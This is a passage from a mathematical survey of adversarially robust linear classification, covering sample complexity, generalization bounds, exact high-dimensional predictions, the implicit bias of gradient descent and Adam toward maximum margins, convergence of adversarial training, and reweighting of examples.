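where λ is slightly above q. For λ = 0 this is a rescaled hinge loss. For λ > 0, it rewards large margins with a negative loss, and this reward cancels the pull of the flipped labels. Take q = λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. A point with a margin of 0.5 under its true label has a loss of −0.4 if the label is right and 5.4 if it is flipped, which averages 0.18. At a margin of 0.2, the losses are −0.1 and 2.7, and the average is again 0.18. Under the rescaled hinge loss the averages would be 0.6 and 0.3, so the noise would push the learner toward smaller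 margins.

Minimizing this surrogate yields a robust error of at most q + τ at budget ε/2, or at cε for any fixed c < 1. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/τ, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2q) for every ℓp norm. Moving from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ adds only a factor of log d to the sample size, whereas with arbitrary labels the same change made the running time d^(O(1/ε²)). The method requires an estimate of q and assumes that label flips do not depend on x, a condition that the one-sided mislabeling in the ramp experiments violates.

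### Why hard problems can look easy

The lower bounds and the experiments are compatible because they concern different data. The hard cases encode cliques or logical formulas in points with only a few nonzero features. The ramp experiments used smooth, centered distributions and labeled the points with a single linear rule. In the cases where all runs agreed, there were at least about a hundred points per feature.

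Of these conditions, the rule behind the labels seems to matter most. Huang and Juba's result from the first section applies to Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, and these inputs are as symmetric as Ho-Nguyen and Wright's theorem requires. If a descent method could minimize the ramp objective quickly on such inputs whatever the labels, it could nearly minimize the average error by using a very small ε. Huang and Juba rule this out under their cryptographic assumption, so for some labelings the method must get stuck or take very long.

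Real data fall in between, and worst-case guarantees give little information about them. Fawzi and colleagues measured average distances of 0.08 for digits and 0.04 for photographs. At budgets that large, 1/ε² is 156 or 625, so a running time of 2^(1/ε²) is infeasible. In practice, the learner can run a descent method on the ramp objective from several starting points, including the hinge solution. It can then use the knapsack calculation to find the exact worst-case error of each result on the sample and keep the best, which will never be worse than the hinge solution. The learner would still need the integer program to show that nothing better exists.

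## How much data robust learning needs

A classifier that withstands attacks on its training sample may still fail under attack on new data. Yin and colleagues cite a neural network that was 96% accurate on adversarially perturbed training photographs from CIFAR-10 but only 47% accurate on perturbed test photographs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that such a network still classified about 87% of the unperturbed test photographs correctly, so most of its failures appeared only under attack. Linear classifiers can behave the same way.

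### Why fitted noise costs more under attack

Suppose one feature equals 5.5y and 10,000 others are independent standard normal noise. The learner sets its weight vector w to the average of yᵢxᵢ over 100 examples. By chance, each noise feature gets a weight of about 0.1 in absolute value. Because these weights come from the training points, the noise features raise the margin of every training point but don't change the average margin of new points. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1 lowers the margin of every point, training or new, by ε‖w‖₁.

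| Average contribution to the margin | Training point | New point |
|---|---|---|
| Useful feature | 30 | 30 |
| Noise features | 100 | 0 |
| Adversary | −80 | −80 |
| Worst-case margin | 50 | −50 |

Individual margins vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 10. The classifier therefore has almost no robust errors on the training sample and an average error of 0.1% on new data, but its robust error on new data is close to 100%. Adding noise features increases the adversary's contribution to the score in proportion to the number of these features, while the random variation in the score grows only as the square root of that number.

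### Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well the class can fit pure noise. It is the average, over random signs σᵢ = ±1, of the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) that any f in the class attains. A low complexity guarantees a small gap between training and test performance for every function in the class.

For robust error, the relevant function is the worst-case margin. Suppose that b = 0 and ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The complexity then involves the largest value of

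(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_* · (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ.

The first term is the ordinary complexity. The second adds at most ε/(2√n) times the largest dual norm in the class, because the average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n in size.

Yin and colleagues proved such a bound for ℓ∞ attacks, with an extra term of εW d^(1−1/p)/√n. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to attacks in any ℓr norm and halved the constant:

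extra complexity ≤ (εW/(2√n)) · max(1, d^(1−1/r−1/p)).

They also showed that the robust complexity is at least as large as both the ordinary complexity and this extra term divided by √2. The extra term depends on the dimension d exactly when 1/r + 1/p < 1. The table gives the factor max(1, d^(1−1/r−1/p)) for the usual norms.

| Attack norm | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖_∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
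| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d |

For ℓ2-bounded weights, the guarantee from the first section also holds for robust error under an ℓ∞ attack if we compute the average margin loss from worst-case margins and add εB√d/(γ√n) to the bound. With γ/B = 0.1 and n = 10,000 as before, and with d = 784 features and ε = 0.01, the added term is 0.028, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary complexity term. The product ε√d is the Euclidean length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation, so the dimension matters here only to the extent that it makes perturbations long relative to the inputs.

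The apparent advantage of ℓ1-bounded weights in the table depends on holding W fixed. If a good classifier has to spread its weight evenly over all features, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm. The learner then needs a larger W, which brings back the factor √d. Limiting the ℓ1 norm helps when a few features suffice. In experiments with handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test robust error, and that the gap widened with the number of features.

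These bounds don't prove that robust learning needs more data, because a particular algorithm may do better than the guarantee for its whole class. The amount of data needed is also limited, because the VC dimension of linear classifiers stays at d + 1 under attack. On the order of d/τ² examples are therefore enough to bring the training robust error of every linear classifier within τ of its true value.

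### Gaussian classes: one example or many

Schmidt and colleagues proved such a gap for two equally common Gaussian classes with means ±θ, where ‖θ‖₂ = √d and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A single example (x, y) is then enough for ordinary learning, because the classifier w = yx has, with high probability, an average error of at most 1%. The average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples suffices for a robust error of at most 1% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε, where ε ≤ ¼, once n reaches a constant times ε²√d.

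The table shows this for d = 1,000,000 features, with ε = 0.25, σ = 0.6·d^(1/4) ≈ 19 and every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1.

| Examples | Average error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 97% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 6% |
| 30 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Each learned weight is the sum of a signal of size 1 and noise of typical size σ/√n. In the score of a new point, the signals add up to d, while the noise partly cancels. The dual norm sums the absolute values of the weights, so the noise does not cancel there and contributes about 0.8σ/√n per feature. The adversary can reduce the average margin to zero or below if ε · 0.8σ/√n exceeds 1, which happens when n is below about 0.64ε²σ², or 14 in this example. Since σ² is of order √d, this threshold is of order ε²√d.

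No algorithm can do much better, whether or not it returns a linear classifier. Suppose that the entries of θ are independent standard normal variables and that σ is a constant times d^(1/4). After n examples, the best estimate of each entry is typically about √n/σ in size. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, all d estimates probably lie between −ε and ε. The adversary can then subtract the estimated class mean from every new point, regardless of the classifier. Given the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

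The gap comes entirely from limited data, since a learner who knew θ could make both errors practically zero in the example. The gap closes when ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4), or 0.008 for a million features, because one training example is then enough for robust learning too.

The gap sometimes exists only for linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that equal ±1 and agree with a class pattern with probability ½ + τ. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example again gives a low average error, but for ε < 3τ a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d/ln d examples to bring its robust error clearly below 50%. Rounding every feature to ±1 before applying the linear classifier undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the extra data is no longer needed. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robust recognition of handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly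 black or white.

### Well-separated classes

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) restates a result by Dan and colleagues for overlapping Gaussian classes. Let L_rob and L_std be the lowest possible robust and average errors. With n examples in d dimensions, a learner can achieve an average error within order L_std·d/n of L_std, but in the worst case any learner's robust error exceeds L_rob by at least order L_rob·d/n. In the balanced example, where L_rob is 15.9% and L_std is 2.3%, the robust rate is about 7 times the average rate.

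Bhattacharjee and colleagues then asked whether a gap remains when some linear classifier has no robust errors, so that both of these lowest errors are zero. They consider distributions whose Euclidean diameter is at most ρ times the distance from the maximum-margin boundary to the nearest point, for a fixed ρ above 20. For every algorithm and every n, they construct such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier has an expected average error of at most a constant times ρ²/n, whatever the dimension. The result holds for every ℓp budget with p > 1.

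In the hard cases, the allowed perturbations are just large enough to close the gap between the classes, so only one boundary has no robust errors. To locate it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows in proportion to the dimension d. A slightly tilted boundary can still label every unperturbed point correctly.

If the best linear boundary stays some distance from every perturbed point, a simple algorithm can learn robustly from much less data. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the sample once. For each example it finds the worst perturbed version z and, if w misclassifies z, adds yz to w. Its expected robust error is at most of order ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is the Euclidean diameter of the perturbed data divided by that distance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this bound as independent of the dimension. For ℓ∞ budgets that is true only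 if ε shrinks as d grows, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has a Euclidean diameter of 2ε√d.

Tolerating a small fraction of harmful perturbations can also close the gap, as in the classes that Robey and colleagues constructed.

### Exact predictions in high dimension

The results so far don't determine the constants, so they can't be used to rank two training methods that both need on the order of d examples. More recent work computes the errors exactly in the limit where n and d grow together at a fixed ratio α = n/d. It assumes Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on a true score w⋆·x, possibly with noise. The learner minimizes a convex loss evaluated at the worst-case margin, plus a penalty.

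The adversary's budget also has to scale with the dimension d, at a rate that depends on the norm. If every feature has variance 1, an ℓ2 budget stays fixed while an ℓ∞ budget shrinks like 1/√d. A budget that shrinks more slowly would eventually let the adversary flip almost every prediction, and one that shrinks faster would have no effect.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) proved that in this limit the errors depend on the learned weights only through their alignment with w⋆, their Euclidean length and their dual norm. A small system of equations determines all three, so we can predict the errors without training a classifier. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely with the predictions. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) extends exact analysis to the errors during training.

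The 2024 paper uses these equations to compare penalties of the form λΣ|wⱼ|^r, with λ tuned separately for each. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) beats the ℓ2 penalty (r = 2) when data are scarce and the attack budget is large. With almost no data, the average error is near 50% under any penalty, but only the ℓ1 penalty also makes the share of correctly classified but vulnerable points vanish. Its error under attack is therefore also near 50%, which is no better than random guessing but lower than under the other penalties.

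Without an attack, the ℓ2 penalty is expected to do best in this Gaussian setting. With one example per feature, the best exponent r falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack budget grows. The complexity bounds favor the dual norm but do not show this gradual change.

### Does more data always help?

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, showed that robust error levels off as α, the number of training samples per dimension, grows. The limit is zero only if there is no label noise and no attack, since some points always lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to push them across it.

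More data can also make robust training unnecessary. If all features have the same variance and are equally exposed to attack, the errors from training with and without perturbations differ by at most a constant divided by α. With enough data, both methods converge to the direction of w⋆, which is the best direction for either error.

With several types of features, the difference can persist. Tanner and colleagues combined a block of robust features with a block of fragile ones. Protecting the fragile block more strongly during training raised the average error but lowered the share of correct predictions that an attack could overturn, even with unlimited data. They prove that this lowers the total robust error when attacks are small enough. Protecting all features equally also worked well, because the same perturbation affects fragile features more.

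In their 2026 paper on consistent attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues found that robust error fell steadily as α grew, and that error under consistent attacks fell faster. Average performance does not always improve with more data. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied Gaussian classes with the linear loss −y w·x, weights between −W and W, and an ℓ∞ budget ε. They proved that if ε exceeds every feature's class mean, the average loss of the robustly trained classifier eventually rises with each additional example.

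Minimizing the worst-case loss gives a feature zero weight unless the sample mean of yxⱼ exceeds the perturbation budget ε in absolute value. Suppose a single feature has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, with ε = 1.2 and the weight bounded by W = 1. The sample mean often exceeds 1.2 by chance in a small sample but rarely in a large one. The expected loss on unperturbed data falls to −0.41 at 4 examples, then rises to −0.16 at 100 and approaches zero. The expected worst-case loss improves throughout, because zero weight is optimal when ε exceeds the true mean.

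Min and colleagues also report that for budgets slightly below the class means, the average loss falls, rises and then falls again. Under the rule for the weights, however, the average loss can only fall when ε is below the true mean, because each additional example makes the correct weight more likely and the wrong sign less likely. Their evidence for the rise at large budgets is stronger, and they observed similar increases in experiments with support vector machines and linear regression.

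### The price of the ramp loss

The amount of data needed also depends on the loss. With the ramp loss, used in the previous section to minimize worst-case error directly, a classifier learns only from points whose margins fall on the loss's sloping part. Wang, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting*, calculated the resulting loss of statistical efficiency for two Gaussian classes in a fixed dimension under a Euclidean budget. They compared the ramp classifier with the class-mean classifier, which averages yᵢxᵢ and rescales it to the same length.

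Let p be the share of points whose worst-case margins fall on the slope under the best classifier. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, the ramp classifier's excess robust error in large samples is 1/p times that of the class-mean classifier. In the balanced example with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, a budget of 0.5, weights of length 1 and a slope between worst-case margins 0 and 1, p is 24%. The ramp classifier then needs about 4.1 times as many examples as the class-mean classifier to reach the same excess error.

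The ratio is larger for irrelevant features with little variance, because the ramp loss also penalizes weight on them less sharply. If such features have a standard deviation of 0.1 in this example, the variance of their learned weights is about 14 times as large as in the class-mean classifier. But the absolute errors from these features are small, and vanish as their variance goes to zero. A wide enough slope can reverse the ranking. The comparison also assumes clean data. The class-mean classifier averages over every point, so a few distant mislabeled points can shift it much more than they shift the ramp classifier.

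## Which margin gradient descent maximizes

On separable data, scaling up the weights of any separating classifier keeps lowering its logistic or exponential loss. The direction of the weights and the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point therefore depend on the optimization algorithm. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency toward particular directions its implicit bias.

An example with two points shows the effect. Let b = 0 and give (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) the label +1. The problem isn't trivial even though the labels are the same, because with b = 0 a point x with label +1 imposes the same condition on w as −x with label −1. The table gives, for three directions of w, how far the point nearest the boundary must move to be misclassified.

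| Direction of w | ℓ1 perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.375 |
| (2, 1) | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the earlier example with (1, 0.5) and its mirror image, each direction is the most robust one against a different attack norm.

### Gradient descent and the ℓ2 distance

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. This classifier also has the lowest worst-case error over small Wasserstein balls. The convergence holds for every separable sample and every starting point if b = 0 and the step size is small enough.

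For the exponential loss, each step is proportional to

Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ) yᵢxᵢ,

where mᵢ is the margin of point i. As the weights grow, the differences between the margins grow too. A point with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the step, relative to its length, as a point with margin 20. Eventually only the points with the smallest margin matter, so the weights approach a nonnegative combination of those points. The maximum-margin classifier is the only direction with this property.

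Soudry and colleagues also showed how fast the weights grow. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that its smallest margin is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows at most like ln ln t. The smallest margin is therefore about ln t and the loss about 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

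In the two-point example, we can solve the equations for the exponential loss and very small steps, with time t measured as the number of steps times their size. The ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5. Starting from zero weights, it is 0.66 at t = 1,000, 0.60 at t = 10⁶ and still 0.55 at t = 10¹². At t = 1,000, the loss is already 0.003 and the classifier is nearly as robust as possible, with an ℓ2 distance of 0.555 compared with the best possible 0.559. On other data, the gap between the distance and its maximum shrinks only like 1/ln t.

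This slow improvement gives a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero. Continuing can be worthwhile even when the loss on held-out data rises, because growing weights increase the loss on each remaining mistake without making mistakes more common. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, sped up the improvement by dividing each step by the size of the gradient, which keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls. The error in the direction then falls like ln t/√t.

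If the learner treats the offset b as the weight of an added constant feature, gradient descent approaches the classifier that minimizes ‖w‖₂² + b², rather than ‖w‖₂², among those with margins of at least 1. For the points (3, 1) with label +1 and (1, −1) with label −1, this classifier has w in the direction (1, 5), and both points are 1.18 from the boundary. The maximum-margin classifier has w in the direction (1, 1), and both points are 1.41 from its boundary. Subtracting the mean of the data before training, as Faghri and colleagues suggest, removes the difference in this example.

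### Other optimizers and other attack norms

Gradient descent is one case of steepest descent, which chooses a norm for the weights and takes a step in the direction v that minimizes

∇L·v + ½‖v‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. An earlier theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues shows that, for the exponential loss and suitably bounded steps, the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ approaches its highest possible value. Faghri and colleagues combined this theorem with the formula for the distance to misclassification. The norm that divides the margin is the dual of the attack norm, so each optimizer maximizes robustness to the attack norm dual to its own.

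| Optimizer | What one step does | Limit in the example | Most robust against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | Moves every weight by the same amount | (1, 1) | ℓ1 attacks |
| Gradient descent | Moves weights in proportion to the gradient | (2, 1) | ℓ2 attacks |
| Coordinate descent | Moves only the weight with the steepest slope | (1, 0) | ℓ∞ attacks |

We can check two of these limits directly. Both points have positive features, so sign gradient descent always raises both weights equally. The loss is always steeper in w₁ than in w₂, so coordinate descent never changes w₂. Soudry and colleagues note that AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, is a form of coordinate descent. AdaBoost is known to tend to produce a large margin relative to ‖w‖₁, so it protects against ℓ∞ attacks.

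The optimizer guarantees the greatest robustness in only one norm. The three solutions generally differ, though they coincide for some data, such as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1. In experiments with synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found that the differences widened as the number of features grew relative to the number of training points.

A norm penalty can replace the choice of optimizer. As the penalty's strength shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the classifier most robust to attacks bounded in the dual norm, and the user doesn't need to know the largest attack budget that the data allow. How the model represents its weights also affects which attacks it is most robust to. A two-layer linear convolutional network computes an ordinary linear score, but gradient descent on its layers leads to the greatest robustness against perturbations whose largest Fourier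 coefficient is bounded. These guarantees all concern the training points, so robust error on new data can still be high.

### Adam

Adam, a popular optimizer for neural networks, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to the gradient's sign, so Adam should behave like sign gradient descent. Earlier work proved this for linear classifiers with decreasing step sizes. Papers on optimizers call the limiting classifier the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier, after the norm used to measure the weights, but it is the classifier most robust to ℓ1 attacks.

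In practice, Adam also adds a small stability constant s to the denominator. The gradient eventually becomes much smaller than s, so the denominator is nearly constant and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes when the step size falls like t^(−a).

For 1/3 < a < 1, the updates start to resemble the gradient after on the order of (ln(1/s))^(1/(1−a)) steps. With a = ½ and the common default s = 10⁻⁸, this is about 340 steps, up to a constant factor. The classifier changes much later. At this transition, the weights have a length of order ln(1/s), and turning them requires a comparable amount of further movement. That movement grows only logarithmically in the sum of the step sizes, so the number of steps needed grows like a power of 1/s. In the two-point example,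 Adam would stay near (1, 1) for a very long time before its ℓ2 distance rose noticeably from 0.53 toward 0.56. If the step size falls like 1/t, the transition takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/s, and the change of direction takes an exponential number.

Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on certain structured data, Adam converges to the ℓ2 solution when it processes one example at a time, but to the solution for ℓ1 attacks when it uses the full sample. On Gaussian data, one-example Adam converged to neither solution, though it ended closer to the ℓ2 one. Stochastic gradient descent converges to the ℓ2 solution for any batch size. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, converges to the solution for ℓ1 attacks for any batch size if it averages over enough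 steps.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied Adam with a constant learning rate (s = 0). They proved that for a linear classifier, Adam still favors robustness to ℓ1 attacks, provided that the gradient's direction converges to a vector without zero entries. The result changes if the same linear score is a product of more than two layers of parameters. The loss then falls so fast that Adam's average of squared gradients shrinks more slowly than the squared gradients, and the average's entries settle into fixed proportions. Adam becomes gradient descent with a fixed scale for each parameter. These scales depend on the starting point, so no single norm describes the solutions that Adam favors.

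### Training on perturbed points

Adversarial training computes the worst perturbation of each point at every step and then takes the gradient at the perturbed points. Suppose that some linear classifier with b = 0 gives every training point a positive worst-case margin at budget ε. Gradient descent then approaches the direction that maximizes

minᵢ (mᵢ − ε‖w‖_*)/‖w‖₂.

The attack determines the norm in the numerator, and the optimizer determines the norm in the denominator. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved this for small step sizes in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. Under an ℓ2 attack, the expression is the ordinary ℓ2 distance minus ε, so adversarial training leads to the same classifier as ordinary training, but it can converge much faster. After T steps, the error in the classifier's direction falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors,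 compared with 1/ln T on unperturbed data.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) helps to explain the gain. It proves that with adversarial training, the worst-case logistic loss falls like (ln t)²/t after t steps. Once the sum of this loss over the training points is below ln 2, every worst-case margin is positive, so every point is more than ε from the boundary. Adversarial training therefore puts every point far from the boundary in polynomially many steps, whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. The paper found that both the adversarial examples and the gradient updates are necessary, because training on adversarial examples with an arbitrary update rule can also be slow.

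Under an ℓ∞ attack, the limit depends on the budget ε. In the two-point example, it is proportional to (½ − ε, ¼ − ε) for ε below ¼, and is (1, 0) for ε from ¼ up to ½. The same soft-thresholding gave the robust classifier for Gaussian classes. At ε = 0.1 the direction is (8, 3), with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 that (1, 0) achieves. The user may thus have to try several budgets to find the most robust classifier by adversarial training, a drawback that Faghri and colleagues also point out.

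### Large steps and very slow convergence

The proof by Li and colleagues requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, November 2026) proves convergence to the same direction under ℓ∞ attacks for any constant step size. It also bounds the error in the direction after t steps by a constant times ln ln t/ln t, which improves on the earlier 1/√(ln t).

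They used the two-point example with ε = ¼ to show that this rate can't be improved in general. When both weights are positive, the attack subtracts ¼ from every feature, so gradient descent trains on (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼). Both perturbed points raise w₁, but only the second raises w₂. As w₂ grows, the second point's worst-case margin exceeds the first's by w₂/4, and its influence shrinks accordingly. For the exponential loss and very small steps from zero, dividing the growth of w₂ by that of w₁ gives

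dw₂/dw₁ = 1/(1 + e^(w₂/4)), and therefore w₁ = w₂ + 4(e^(w₂/4) − 1).

So w₁ grows exponentially in w₂. Since w₁ is about 4 ln t, w₂ is about 4 ln ln t. Both weights grow without bound, and the direction approaches (1, 0) only because w₁ grows faster. The ratio w₂/w₁ falls from 0.32 at t = 1,000 to 0.21 at t = 10⁶ and 0.13 at t = 10¹².

The slow convergence does little harm here. Every direction between (1, 1) and (1, 0) puts both points at an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.375 from the decision boundary, which exceeds the budget of 0.25, so long before the direction converges, the classifier makes no robust errors on the training points.

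Feng and Paudice proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training lacks two convergence properties of ordinary logistic regression. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps may make the loss go up and down at first, but it eventually decreases steadily, and a well-chosen large step size can bring it down to order 1/T² after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. For adversarial training with any budget below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they constructed a single training point on which the worst-case loss after T steps stays above a positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often.

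The construction uses a data point with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny features, each smaller than the budget. The best weight for every tiny feature is zero, but the penalty ε|wⱼ| has a kink at zero, so each step overshoots and the weight jumps back and forth. Together, these 16T⁴ weights can outweigh the useful feature, though each has little effect alone. The construction shows that no rate holds uniformly over all data sets, although a problem with this many irrelevant features is extreme. This is consistent with the earlier rates, whose constants depend on the data set.

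### Stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks

When no classifier has a positive worst-case margin on every point, or the loss is the squared loss, the weights usually converge to a finite solution instead of growing forever. Sabelli derived the whole learning curve for stochastic gradient descent that sees each example once, on data from two Gaussian classes, with the number of examples proportional to the number of features d. As d grows, the worst-case risk concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations, for both logistic regression and least squares.

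The least-squares case with one Gaussian class shows most clearly what the attack changes. Let σ² be the mean squared residual without an attack. For Gaussian residuals, the mean absolute residual is √(2/π)σ, so half the expected worst-case squared loss is

½[σ² + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖₂σ + ε²‖w‖₂²].

The gradient of the adversarial risk is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)ε‖w‖₂/σ, plus the gradient of a squared-norm penalty ½λ‖w‖₂² with λ = ε² + √(2/π)εσ/‖w‖₂. Adversarial training therefore behaves like ordinary training with a learning rate and a penalty that both change as the fit improves. Sabelli proved that this equivalence describes the risk of the stochastic method up to constant factors. When the ratio ‖w‖₂/σ converges, the final weights solve a penalized regression problem with the limiting penalty.

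A constant learning rate is less reliable under attack. In least squares without noise, every example's gradient is zero at the solution, so a small enough constant rate moves the weights steadily closer to it. Under attack, an example's worst-case loss is positive whenever w is nonzero, so the gradients of individual examples keep moving the weights even at the optimum. Sabelli proved that no constant rate guarantees steady progress toward the minimizer.

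### Reweighting examples or groups

A learner who wants to lower worst-group error may give examples from a rare group more weight. With the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by q has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln q, because

q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q)).

On separable data the margins grow without limit while ln q stays fixed, so the weights eventually make no difference to the direction.

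Zhai proved that when a linear classifier is trained with the logistic loss on linearly independent inputs, its direction can converge only to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier if the training loss goes to zero, however the training examples are weighted. Linear independence requires at least as many features as examples. The example weights may change during training, as in Group DRO, as long as none approaches zero. If they settle at positive values, a small enough step size guarantees convergence.

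In a two-point example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have label +1, and the second point has ten times the weight of the first. Gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero with very small steps, gives w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ln(1 + 10t) after training time t. With equal weights, w₁/w₂ would stay at 1. A ratio below 1 means the boundary is farther from the second point than from the first.

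| Training | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|
| Stopped at time 10 | 0.52 |
| Stopped at time 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Stopped at time 10⁶ | 0.86 |
| Never stopped | 1 |
| Penalty ½λ‖w‖₂² with λ = 1 | 0.32 |
| Penalty ½λ‖w‖₂² with λ = 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Loss 1/m for margins above 1, never stopped | 0.46 |

Early stopping helps because it ends training while the margins are still small enough for a difference of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to matter. A penalty limits the margins permanently, but it has to be strong. With λ = 0.001, the weighted training loss falls to 0.01 and the reweighting loses much of its effect, whereas with λ = 1 the loss stays at 2.3. Zhai also found that regularization makes reweighting effective only when the regularization noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. This agrees with the earlier finding that Group DRO needs strong regularization in large networks.

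The last row uses a loss with a polynomial tail. Multiplying 1/m by q has the same effect as dividing the margin m by q, so the factor's influence doesn't fade as margins grow. Zhai tested such a loss on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, and compared ordinary training with reweighting and Group DRO. When training stopped, the normalized weight vectors were only about 0.06 apart with the logistic loss, but more than 0.22 apart and still moving apart with the polynomial loss.

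Deleting examples from the common group or adding new ones to the rare group can also work, because it can change which points are nearest to the boundary, and those points determine the maximum-margin classifier.
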